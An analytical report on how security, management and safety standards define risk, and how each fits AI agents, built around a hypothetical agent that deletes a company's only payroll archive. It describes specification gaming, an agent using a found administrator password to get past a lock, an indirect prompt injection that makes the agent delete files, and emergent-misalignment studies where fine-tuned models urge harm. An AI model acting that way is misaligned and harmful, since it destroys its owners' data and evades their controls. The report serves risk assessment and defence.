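# Defining risk for systems that can act beyond their designers' anticipated behaviour

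## Risk, threat, vulnerability and hazard

Risk assessment means working out in advance what harm a system could do or suffer, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers, insurers and governments all do it, but they do not all mean the same thing by "risk". Security engineers, who protect computers, buildings and borders against people with bad intentions, usually mean the chance that a threat will exploit a weakness and cause damage. Safety engineers, who work on things like machinery, aircraft and medical devices, mean the probability of harm together with its severity.

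Both definitions were developed around systems whose designers had largely specified their behaviour in advance. Developers of current AI systems instead run an optimisation procedure that adjusts billions of numerical values until the system's outputs fit a body of data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that this leaves developers without a complete blueprint of the system's internal logic, so they can predict its behaviour less well than the builder of a conventional machine can. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, usually through software tools. An agent can reach its goal by a route that nobody considered, and do damage on the way, without any intruder or defect.

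Specialists disagree about how to define risk for systems that can act in ways their designers did not anticipate. Some hold that the security definition already covers these systems if "threat" is read broadly. Others would start from hazards, or want the definition to account for what assessors do not know. Still others would limit assessments to behaviour that could be foreseen with reasonable effort. Much of this disagreement depends on the wording of a few standard documents, and that wording is more complicated than one-line summaries suggest.

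### Threats and vulnerabilities

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), published as RFC 4949 in the document series that includes the internet's technical standards, defines risk as expected loss. Shirey measures it by how likely one specific threat is to take advantage of one specific vulnerability and cause one specific kind of harm. An assessor who follows this definition works through named combinations of threat, vulnerability and result one at a time, so a combination that nobody names adds nothing to the total.

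Estimating the losses from these combinations in money is a separate step, which Shirey calls risk analysis. The analyst lists the valuable resources and the threats to them, estimates how often each loss would occur and what it would cost, and multiplies the two to get an expected loss per year. The analyst may then recommend where to spend on countermeasures. Shirey concedes that organisations often lack the data, time or expertise to do this in full, and cites US defence policies that prescribe controls without listing threats at all.

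In Shirey's glossary, "threat" has a broader meaning than in everyday speech. A threat exists wherever an entity, circumstance, capability, action or event could cause harm. An intentional threat is a possible attack by an intelligent party, such as a lone intruder or a criminal organisation. An accidental threat is a possible human error or omission, equipment malfunction, or natural disaster such as a fire or an earthquake. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes accidents in its list of threat sources. People use "threat" in both Shirey's broad sense and a much narrower one, often without noticing. Shirey records the narrower sense as a hostile party's ability and intent to attack, and notes that such a party needs a motive, a method and an opportunity.

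The best-known formula in this field is risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. It is common in US homeland security, where officials have to compare bombings with hurricanes. The Department of Homeland Security's official risk lexicon (DHS, 2010) defines risk more loosely, as the potential for an unwanted outcome, which analysts assess as a *function* of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. The lexicon introduces multiplication in its entry on likelihood, where the chance of a successful attack is the chance that someone attempts one (how threat is usually quantified) times the chance that the attempt succeeds (how vulnerability is usually quantified). Multiplying that by the consequence gives an expected loss.

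The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework", but credited the department with only some of the basic capabilities in risk analysis, for some portions of its mission. Multiplying the three terms also assumes that each stays fixed while the others change. DHS warns that this assumption can fail where human will is involved, because the probability of an event may then depend on its consequences, as when an attacker picks a target because an attack there would have a large effect.

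An example in the same lexicon shows how much a risk estimate can depend on which causes of damage are counted. A successful attack or a natural disaster can damage an imaginary system. The chance that someone attempts an attack is 0.05, the chance that the guards fail to stop it is 0.1, and the chance that the security equipment then fails is 0.3, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.0015. The chance of a natural disaster is 0.2. The chance of damage from either cause is therefore 1 − (0.8 × 0.9985), or 0.2012. An analyst who counted only attacks would report 0.0015 and miss more than 99 per cent of the chance of damage.

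DHS clearly intends the formula to cover more than enemies, but its definitions are inconsistent on this point. The threat entry covers natural occurrences as well as people, and for anything unintentional it sets the threat term equal to the likelihood that the hazard will manifest. Under the hazard entry, however, a threat is directed at something, unlike a hazard, and the adversary entry adds that a threat has both intent and capability. An earthquake is therefore a threat under the first entry but not under the other two.

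Vulnerability is easier to define. DHS describes it as a feature that leaves an asset open to exploitation or susceptible to a hazard, so a house on a flood plain is vulnerable even though floods involve no intent. In the broadest sense, then, a threat is a person, event or condition that could cause harm through a weakness, and a vulnerability is that weakness.

### Effects on objectives

Managers need a definition of risk that covers exchange rates and late deliveries as well as burglary. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation, good or bad, from what the organisation expected, so the definition covers both a product that sells far better than planned and one that flops. ISO's 2009 vocabulary of risk terms has the same definition. Its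 notes, which the records research project InterPARES Trust reproduces, add that objectives may be financial, environmental or related to health and safety, and may belong to a whole organisation or a single product.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also use this definition of risk, taken from ISO 31000, in their joint information security standard, ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). The older idea that threats exploit vulnerabilities and so harm an organisation appears in the seventh note to the definition, not in the definition itself, and the drafters claim there only that information security risks *can* take this form.

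The definitions of the parts do not require an enemy either. A threat in 27005 is a potential cause of an incident that can damage a system or harm an organisation. A source of risk may be human, environmental or technical, and a human source may act without intending harm. A vulnerability is a weakness of an asset, or of a control that protects it, "that can be exploited", which still suggests that somebody does the exploiting. The standard also describes uncertainty as a full or partial lack of information about an event, its consequence or its likelihood, and the risk that remains after an organisation has taken precautions can include risk that nobody has identified.

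This definition is weak for AI because objectives always belong to someone. Touzet and colleagues set ISO 31000 aside for roughly this reason. The standard is mainly about an organisation managing its own affairs, whereas an advanced AI system may harm people who have nothing to do with its developer. They add that many experts dislike counting unexpected benefits as risk.

### Hazards and harm

Safety standards, by contrast, start from harm. Committees that write safety clauses into product standards work from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014). The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. None of these definitions refers to an attacker.

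The probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a table saw, these are how often a hand is near the blade, how often the wood kicks back, and whether a guard or a quick reaction prevents or limits the injury. Designers can work on any of the three, and ISO/IEC tell them to design the hazard out first, add guards second and rely on warnings last, since people ignore warnings.

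ISO/IEC Guide 51 uses "safe" to mean protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, although the public tends to take it to mean protected from every hazard. The term therefore does not cover hazards that nobody has recognised. The guide also asks designers to consider uses they never intended, under the heading of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but this refers to human behaviour, such as that of children or elderly users.

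Touzet and colleagues nevertheless apply the guide's definition to AI almost unchanged. They define AI risk as the combination of the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse and the severity of the outcomes. Their paper places this beside an older account by the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, which includes the scenario itself as a third component. They use "threat" in the narrow sense, keeping "threat modelling" for the part of the work that usually assumes an adversary who intends harm.

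"Risk" without a qualifier means the likelihood and severity of harm. A hazard is a state or condition of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Which way the harm runs

The usual shorthand is that security deals with harm to a system from its surroundings, while safety deals with harm the system might do to them. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, credits this formulation to the assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, and warns that it is not a complete definition. Zhao is concerned that Chinese engineers use a single word, *anquan*, for both ideas, so a review meeting can discuss a "safety risk" without anyone asking whether it needs a threat model. English has separate words, and the choice between them has consequences. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and put national security and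 criminal misuse at the centre of its mission.

Safety and security affect each other. An intruder who disables a train's brakes turns a security failure into a safety accident. A remote diagnostic port that engineers fit for safety gives an intruder a way in. Zhao concludes that engineers should keep the two ideas apart and then study how they interact. This seems right, but it leaves open how to classify an event that belongs clearly to neither.

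The two professions also look for different causes. For security, Zhao lists attackers, insiders, malware, compromised suppliers and unauthorised access. For safety, the list is failures, performance limits, external disturbances, foreseeable misuse and organisational defects. One branch of safety engineering already deals with harm that can occur without an attacker or a fault. Car makers call it "safety of the intended functionality", and it covers, for example, a driver-assistance camera that works as designed but cannot cope with the road ahead.

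### The file server

Suppose a company gives an agent the sole job of keeping a file server below 80 per cent full, and allows it to compress or delete files. When the server nears the limit, the agent deletes a large folder because nobody has opened it for a year. The folder is the only copy of the payroll archive, and losing it costs the company $400,000. No one attacked the system, nothing broke, and the agent met its target without exceeding its permissions.

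None of the definitions above fits this event easily. Shirey's accidental threats are human errors or omissions, malfunctions and natural disasters. The deletion was not a malfunction, so it qualifies only as an omission by whoever forgot to put the archive off limits. The vulnerability was the agent's permission to delete a file with no second copy, but nobody exploited it in the ordinary sense. Under ISO 31000, how the deletion is classed depends on which objectives the company wrote down. If the only one was free disk space, the deletion counts as a favourable effect. Under Guide 51, there is harm to assess only if the assessor treats a data file as property.

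The directional test does no better, because its answer depends on where the assessor draws the boundary between the system and its surroundings. If the boundary encloses only the server, the agent is part of the surroundings that harmed the system, so this is a security matter. If it encloses only the agent, the system harmed its surroundings, so this is a safety matter. If it encloses the whole company, the loss happened inside the system and neither category applies. DHS also distinguishes adaptive risks, where people change their plans in response to defences, from non-adaptive ones such as tornadoes and technological hazards. The agent is technology, so it would be classed as non-adaptive, yet it does adapt to defences. If the company locks the payroll folder, the agent will look for disk space in another folder.

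Classification matters because it determines what goes into the sum. Suppose outside attackers try to destroy the archive twice a year, with a 0.05 chance of success each time, and the agent has a 0.0005 chance of deleting it on any given day. The loss is $400,000 either way.

| What the assessor counts | Occasions per year | Chance of loss on each | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | 2 attempts | 0.05 | $40,000 |
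| The agent, if only attackers count as threats | 0 attempts | not applicable | $0 |
| The agent, if any cause of the loss counts | 365 days | 0.0005 | $73,000 |

The zero in the middle row is arithmetically correct, because the agent makes no attacks and zero times any vulnerability and consequence is zero. In the bottom row, 365 times 0.0005 gives 0.1825 losses a year, or one every five and a half years on average, which is then multiplied by the cost of a loss. This assumes that the company rebuilds the archive and exposes it again immediately after each loss. If the company can lose it only once in a year, the chance of losing it to the agent is 1 − 0.9995³⁶⁵, about 0.167, and the expected loss falls to about $67,000. The same correction reduces the attackers' figure to $39,000, so the order does not change.

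The 0.0005 daily chance is an assumption, and it is less certain than the other figures. A company can count intrusion attempts in its logs and estimate how many get through, but it has no comparable record for an agent it installed last month. The figure does not have to be accurate, because the agent costs more than the attackers at any daily chance above about 0.00027, or one in 3,650.

Guide 51's three factors show how such a probability might arise. Suppose the agent has to free up space on one day in twenty (exposure), on such a day it picks the payroll folder one time in a hundred (the hazardous event), and nobody can recover the only copy (no possibility of limiting the harm). The daily probability of harm is then 0.05 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0005. A backup that works nine times out of ten would change the last factor to 0.1 and cut the yearly figure to $7,300.

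An assessor who counted only attackers would report $40,000 of the $113,000 total. Spending would probably then go to passwords and firewalls, which do nothing to stop an agent that already has access and permission to delete.

The formula may not be at fault, because the DHS entry on threat instructs analysts to use, for anything unintentional, the likelihood that the hazard will manifest. With a threat of 0.1825 a year, a vulnerability of 1 (since nothing stands in the way of the deletion) and a consequence of $400,000, the formula gives $73,000 a year instead of zero. According to the hazard entry in the same lexicon, however, a threat is aimed at something, so a reader would have good grounds for leaving the agent out. It is therefore unclear whether the definition is wrong or people have read it too narrowly.

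## What it means to act beyond the original programming

People who want a new definition of risk for AI often argue that an AI system can act beyond its original programming. That phrase has several meanings. When the agent on the file server deleted the payroll archive, nobody had written a rule telling it to, and nobody at the company expected it. But the agent had permission to delete files, and a little checking would have revealed the danger. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the agent went beyond its programming, because one means written rules and the other means permissions.

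The argument is much older than machine learning, and its early versions are more careful than the slogans people took from them.

### Lovelace and Turing

In the 1840s the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it could not originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that limit holds for every machine, any harm a machine does results from an order somebody gave, and an assessor who has read all the orders has covered everything that can go wrong.

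In Lovelace's account, people specify the engine's steps without necessarily knowing the results in advance. She pointed out that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had worked through, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. She also imagined making up laws for series of numbers and setting the engine to work on them to get results that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she doubted that this would be of much use.

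A century later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) answered a stronger version of her remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out what they would do hurriedly and took risks, such as assuming that the voltage was the same in two places. He blamed the belief that machines cannot surprise us on a fallacy that he thought was especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that a person who learns a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

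Turing's surprises prove less than they seem to, because they came from his own shortcuts and a slower calculation would have removed them. Another of his examples is harder to dismiss. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, which replied to any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. There are 9 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-figure numbers, and trying them all at two seconds each would take more than 500 million years. But the program was unpredictable only to someone who saw the replies and not the code, since Turing could have predicted any single reply by running a second copy.

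The part of Turing's paper most relevant to AI is about machines that learn. He proposed starting with a simple program and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected the machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

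Turing also noticed that people misquote Lovelace as saying that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do. Her sentence does not contain "only", and it is still true, since machines can do what we know how to order. The version with "only" is false of a machine that learns, unless "order" includes giving the machine examples and letting it work out the rest.

### Wiener and Samuel

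Ten years after Turing's paper, Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), thought the belief was dangerous because people inferred from it that they could always step in and correct a machine.

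His main example was a program that played checkers. The simplest such program scores each possible move by adding up quantities such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews the record of past games and changes the weights to those that best fit the games it won. Suppose one move gains a piece and another gains no piece but opens up three more moves. With a weight of 4 on pieces and 1 on freedom, the moves score 4 and 3, and the program takes the piece. If learning from past games raises the weight on freedom to 2, the scores become 4 and 6, and the program chooses the second move, though nobody has edited its code.

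Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, using tactics that might be quite unforeseen. He granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would do so too late. For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt making bottles he could not sell before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener therefore argued that people should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The company with the file server made the same mistake as the factory owner, because it specified only free disk space as the purpose when it also wanted its payroll kept intact.

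Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied that September in *Science*, which had printed Wiener's article. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of his reply. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that has not been put in. Any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those by rules the programmer specified.

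Commenting on another of Wiener's papers two decades later, Samuel (1981) conceded that computers had advanced in ways Wiener could not have foreseen. But he still thought Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", and accused people who shared them of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

The two men agreed more than their tone suggests, since neither thought that the checkers program disobeyed its instructions. They differed over what counts as putting something in. Samuel supplied the list of quantities and the rule for changing their weights, and the games determined the weights. If the games count as something Samuel put in, his claim is true but not reassuring, because he had not worked out what effect they would have. If only what he had in mind counts, the claim is false of his own program.

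His point about will still holds, since surprising play is no evidence that a program has purposes of its own. Wiener's argument also holds, because it doesn't depend on the machine having a will, only on a badly chosen purpose and a machine that works faster than people can check it.

Samuel's exception for malfunctions is also too narrow to cover the cases that matter here. Turing had distinguished errors of functioning, where a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, such as the payroll deletion, where a machine with no fault produces a false or unsuitable result.

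### How training settles what nobody wrote down

Samuel at least chose the quantities that his program weighed. Developers of current AI models do not do even that. They write a program that turns an input *x*, such as a piece of text, into an output through a long series of arithmetical steps. The steps use a very large set of adjustable numbers, the model's weights, which mathematicians write together as *θ*, so the output is *f*(*x*; *θ*). The developers then collect *n* examples, each an input *xᵢ* with a desired output *yᵢ*, and choose a loss function ℓ, which measures how far an actual output is from the desired one. A training procedure changes *θ* a little at a time to reduce the average loss:

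(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*), *yᵢ*)

Later stages of training often use ratings of the model's outputs instead of desired outputs, but they also adjust *θ* to improve a score. People specify the form of *f*, the loss function, the training procedure and the choice of examples. For an input that is not among the examples, the finished weights determine the output, although nobody has specified what it should be.

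Suppose a model is trained on two examples, in which 0 should give 0 and 1 should give 1. The rules *y* = *x* and *y* = *x*² both fit the examples perfectly, but for an input of 10, the first gives 10 and the second gives 100. The loss is zero in both cases, so a developer who looks only at the loss cannot tell which rule the training has produced. The developer can find out by trying 10, but a model that accepts any text has too many possible inputs for anyone to test more than a small sample.

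Developers accept that some systems will act beyond their original programming because programming every response in advance is unworkable for the tasks they have in mind. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), explains that fire alarms and airbags also act without human control, but a system with a more complex task will meet situations for which nobody can program a response in advance. Touzet and colleagues contrast trained models with a web search engine, whose developers can explain what individual files of code are for and investigate why a search gave a particular result. They add that watching a model in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about how it will behave in other environments.

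A trained model still follows its code, calculating *f*(*x*; *θ*) step by step like any other program. Many models use random numbers to choose among possible outputs, but the code specifies that too. In this literal sense, no AI system has ever acted beyond its programming, and the same is true of a pocket calculator. Turing addressed the apparent paradox that a machine can learn while its rules stay fixed. He wrote that the rules that change in learning are of a humbler kind, with only temporary validity, and suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. In a modern model, the form of *f* and the training procedure correspond to the constitution, and the weights to the laws passed under it.

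### Four kinds of unanticipated behaviour

No system literally acts beyond its original programming, so people who use the phrase must mean something else, and they mean at least four things. Behaviour is *unspecified* if no one wrote a rule for it, *unpredicted* if the designers did not expect it, *unforeseeable* if no reasonable effort would have revealed it beforehand, and *unauthorised* if it falls outside the permissions the system was given. This report uses "unanticipated" as the general term where the difference does not matter.

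Nobody specified or predicted the deletion on the file server, but it was foreseeable and authorised. Small changes to the story would reverse each of these judgements.

| Kind of behaviour | Does the payroll deletion qualify? | A change to the story that reverses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | Yes | The company replaces the agent with a script that deletes any folder nobody has opened for a year |
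| Unpredicted | Yes | The agent deletes old folders in a trial, and the company notes this and installs it anyway |
| Unforeseeable | No | The agent compresses a harmless folder, and this sets off an undiscovered fault in the disk that destroys the archive |
| Unauthorised | No | The company locks the payroll folder, and the agent finds an administrator's password and uses it |

A script can follow a written rule exactly and still surprise the person who wrote the rule but forgot about the payroll, so conventional software can also cause harm that nobody predicted. A trained system, meanwhile, can behave in ways that people fully expect although nobody specified them, as when an agent reliably clears out temporary files first. The absence of a written rule for a behaviour does not by itself show that nobody could have expected it.

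Whether behaviour is foreseeable depends on how much effort counts as reasonable, and the law has its own test for this. In the earlier calculation, the agent needed to free up space on one day in twenty, and on those days it picked the payroll folder one time in a hundred. A company that only watched a working server would have to wait about 5,990 days, or more than sixteen years, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the deletion. With a copy of the server, it could fill the disk on purpose and make the agent clear it repeatedly, which would give the same chance after about 300 trials. It would be quicker still to ask which folders on the server have no second copy. The deletion was foreseeable because two of these three methods take little effort, and a company that considered only the slow one would have wrongly concluded that it was not.

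The dispute over risk changes depending on whether acting "beyond the original programming" means unspecified, unpredicted, unauthorised or unforeseeable behaviour. Almost everything a trained model does is unspecified, including a correct translation, so if unspecified behaviour is the problem, an assessment has to cover the system's entire output. Whether behaviour is unpredicted depends on who is predicting. An agent's manufacturer may have seen a behaviour a dozen times that its customers have never heard of, and then the remedy is to tell them. Unauthorised behaviour is familiar to security engineers, who already deal with employees and programs that exceed their permissions. Only unforeseeable behaviour is a problem for every method that works from a list of hazards, because by definition nobody could have put it on the list with reasonable effort. If people cannot predict the particular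 choices of a system more capable than themselves, as some argue, unforeseeable behaviour would become more common.

### Autonomy in the standards

The word "autonomous" can cause the same confusion. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines an autonomous system as one that can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that works without human intervention under specified conditions is only *automated*, and one constrained by external intervention, control or oversight is *heteronomous*. The standard defines an AI agent as an automated entity that takes actions to achieve its goals, so an agent need not be autonomous in this sense.

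The file-server agent was not autonomous in this sense. It kept the same goal after the deletion and stayed on the server where the company had put it. If it had also started tidying the company's mail system, that would have changed its domain of use and made it autonomous, even if its permissions covered the mail system. Autonomy is therefore not the same as unauthorised behaviour, and a system can do a great deal of unanticipated damage without being autonomous.

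Other bodies set a much lower bar for calling a system autonomous. bidt compares the ISO/IEC definition with one from acatech, the German academy of engineering, which calls a system autonomous if it can reach a *predetermined* goal independently, adapting to the situation without human control or detailed programming. In a NIST framework for unmanned systems, the operator or another system likewise assigns the goals. The file-server agent would count as autonomous under the acatech definition. bidt observes that ISO and IEC contradict these definitions, and asks how a goal the system chose itself would relate to people's reasons for building it.

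The ISO/IEC vocabulary also has an internal tension. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs for a given set of *human-defined* objectives. A system that replaced its objective with one of its own would be autonomous, but on a strict reading it would no longer be an AI system, because its outputs would not serve an objective that a human had defined.

It is also hard to tell when a goal has changed. An agent that has to keep a disk below 80 per cent full may set itself the intermediate goal of keeping log files short. Samuel would have called this a subsidiary intention derived from the programmer's. Someone who watched the agent spend weeks on log files might reasonably say it had a new goal. An assessor who uses the ISO/IEC definition has to choose between these descriptions, even though the agent's behaviour may be identical under both.

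### A result that experts did not expect

How well experts anticipate the behaviour of trained systems is partly an empirical question. The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature*. The researchers gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on a small set of about 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code containing a security hole without mentioning it.

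The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to human interests. For example, it recommended harmful acts or asserted that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the team repeated the training with the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. The code alone therefore could not have caused the misaligned answers, and its apparent purpose seems to have mattered.

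Before publication, the team surveyed researchers, who found the result highly unexpected. Nobody had specified the behaviour, since the examples contained nothing about enslaving anyone.

Later work suggests that the effect does not require malicious training data. *Position* (2026) reports results from models fine-tuned on non-malicious data about either aesthetic or scatological preferences. The researchers collected 150 answers to each of eight questions from the original study, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. For the aesthetic data, 54 of 918 coherent answers were misaligned (5.88 per cent), and for the scatological data 47 of 1,039 were (4.52 per cent). Kaczér and colleagues had obtained 4.01 per cent with deliberately misaligned code.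 If malicious and harmless data can produce similar rates, a developer cannot rule out the effect by inspecting the data for malice.

The measured size of the effect varies a great deal. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers tested three models, narrowly fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport, with 168 questions from outside those fields and eight answers to each. They classed 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the answers as misaligned. The gap between these figures and the 4 to 6 per cent above mainly shows how much the rate depends on how researchers measure it, because the questions and the test were different.

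The same experimenters paired misaligned and aligned answers written by the medical model, then measured how much fine-tuning had raised the odds of the misaligned one. The odds rose in all three models for nine out of ten pairs in a small validation set. Fine-tuning in finance or sport had evidently pushed the models towards some of the same answers as fine-tuning in medicine.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the numbers that a model computes internally when it reads a test question. Using recordings made before the narrow fine-tuning, they could predict to some degree how aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so some of the apparent surprise was already measurable in the model. They also varied the training schedule in search of weights that fitted the narrow data equally well but left the model better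 behaved elsewhere, which would correspond to finding *y* = *x* rather than *y* = *x*² in the two-rule case above. They found no strong examples.

A more sceptical study, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), reproduced the misalignment, but at first a few aligned examples erased it almost at once. After the researchers normalised the data while preserving its meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Their internal representations swung back and forth throughout training, whether the models were becoming more aligned or less. The study concluded that the effect is much more brittle than earlier work implied, and that part of it may come from quirks of the data sets and tests. If the effect depends on surface features of the data, it is easier to remove but harder for an assessor to forecast.

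The original result was unspecified and unpredicted, but it was probably foreseeable. A short list of questions about subjects other than code was enough to reveal it, though the experts had no reason to think of asking them in advance. Since publication, any developer who fine-tunes a model has been able to run the same check. The survey is also a poor guide to how often experts miss such things, because the team ran it on a result it had found striking enough to publish. Asking experts to forecast the results of a random sample of training runs, most of which presumably turn out much as their developers expect, would give a better measure.

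## The view that the threat definition already covers such systems

People who would keep the security definition of risk for AI hold that "threat" has always covered accidents and breakdowns as well as enemies, and that an agent that deletes the wrong folder is one more accident. On this view, the assessor who left the file-server agent out of the accounts, and reported $40,000 a year instead of $113,000, may have misread the definition. Few of these people argue the view at length, and most just extend the existing vocabulary to agents, so the case for it depends largely on the wording of the standards they use.

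### Threats without attackers

The fullest wording is in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), written for US federal agencies but open to use by other organisations. It defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, individuals or the nation through an information system, by way of unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. The source of a threat may be somebody's intent to exploit a vulnerability or "a situation and method that may accidentally exploit a vulnerability". This removes one of the difficulties with the payroll deletion, in which nobody set out to exploit the agent's permissions, because the definition doesn't require intent.

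NIST sorts threat sources into four types: adversarial (hostile attacks), accidental (human errors), structural (failures of the organisation's own hardware, software or environmental controls) and environmental (disasters and failures outside the organisation's control). The same kind of event can come from different types of source. A server may go offline because of an outside attack or a malicious administrator, but it may also go offline without anyone intending harm, because of an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

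The type of threat source affects how an assessor estimates likelihood. For an adversary, the assessor looks at intent, capability and choice of targets. For any other source, the guide recommends historical evidence, empirical data or other factors. In both cases the assessor then estimates the chance that the event, if it happens, does damage, and combines the two estimates. None of this requires the agent to want anything, so an assessor of the file server would skip the questions about intent and look for records of what this agent or similar ones had done. If there were none, the assessor would use data from the 300 trials on a copied server.

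An assessor can also choose where to begin. A threat-oriented analysis starts from a list of threat sources, so it misses the agent if nobody lists it. An asset-oriented analysis starts from the organisation's critical assets and works back to the events that could destroy them. A company that started from the payroll archive would ask which accounts had permission to delete it and would find the agent's account among them, without having to predict that the agent would pick that folder. NIST warns that the choice of starting point can cause assessors to overlook some risks, and suggests adding a second analysis with a different starting point. Engineers who start from hazards also work back from harm, but they don't describe the causes as threats.

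The guide appeared in 2012, long before companies gave language models control of file servers, so its drafters were not thinking of trained agents. If the wording still fits such a system naturally, that counts in its favour, but nobody had checked it against one when the guide was written.

### Three places for an agent

A risk assessment can treat an agent as a weakness that someone else exploits, as the route an attack takes, or as the source of the threat.

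Suppose an outsider learns that the agent deletes old folders when the disk fills up. The outsider cannot open the payroll folder but can upload large files through the company's website, so they fill the disk and wait. The outsider is the threat source, and the agent's habit of deleting old folders is the vulnerability. If this raises the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.08 per attempt, the expected annual loss from two attempts a year rises from $40,000 to $64,000. The extra $24,000 is counted as loss from attackers, and the agent is not listed as a threat. The company can remove this extra loss by changing how the agent treats old folders.

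An agent is the means when it carries out the outsider's instructions. Here the outsider uploads a document with a hidden sentence telling any AI system that reads it to delete the payroll folder, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. The agent reads the document while deciding what to compress, and deletes the folder. It has carried the instruction to a place the outsider could not reach, much as an infected laptop carries a virus past a firewall. The weakness is partly in the agent, which did not separate its owner's instructions from text it read, and partly in the server, which accepts any deletion the agent requests. The company could leave the agent as it is and make the server wait for a person's approval before deleting anything.

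The original story has no outsider. The agent is the threat source because it starts the event, the missing second copy is the vulnerability, and the expected loss is $73,000 a year. An assessor who looked for the agent's role only in attacks would therefore count only $24,000 of the $97,000 a year that the agent adds to the expected loss.

It is less clear which of the four types of source the agent belongs to. Structural is the nearest, since the agent is software that the company controls, but NIST describes structural sources as failures, and this software did what its makers built it to do. Accidental would fit if the source were the manager who granted the permission. But the guide presents its types as examples, and the deletion meets the general description of a situation that accidentally exploits a vulnerability. An assessor can therefore include the agent easily under the definition,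 but will have more trouble if a form requires choosing one of the four types.

The agent can be a threat source without being an actor with aims of its own, just as a power cut can. People disagree about whether an AI system can be such an actor, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is one of the cases in that dispute.

### The definition in current use

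In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets aside the flaws that agents share with other software and sorts the remaining risks into three classes. The first is attacks through data that a model learns from or reads while working. The second is models with a planted backdoor. The third is uncompromised models whose behaviour may still "pose a threat to confidentiality, availability, or integrity". These traditional goals of information security mean keeping information from people who should not see it, available to people who need it, and free from improper alteration or destruction.

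CAISI gives two examples of how an uncompromised model can do this. The model may pursue misaligned objectives, or it may engage in specification gaming, meeting the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The payroll deletion comes close to specification gaming, since the agent met its disk-space target by destroying something the company needed. A few days later, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* stated more plainly that models may take actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

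The request is good evidence of how a US standards body uses the word "threat", but it is neither a standard nor binding. CAISI asked whether some existing cybersecurity practices might be unsuitable for agents, so it had not settled the matter. It also asked about ways to undo an agent's unwanted actions, and these would have saved the archive whatever the deletion was called.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the risk formula, threat × vulnerability × consequence, to AI and argues that AI can raise all three factors at once. AI can make malicious people more capable, add weaknesses through systems that nobody fully understands, and speed up events so that failures are harder to contain.

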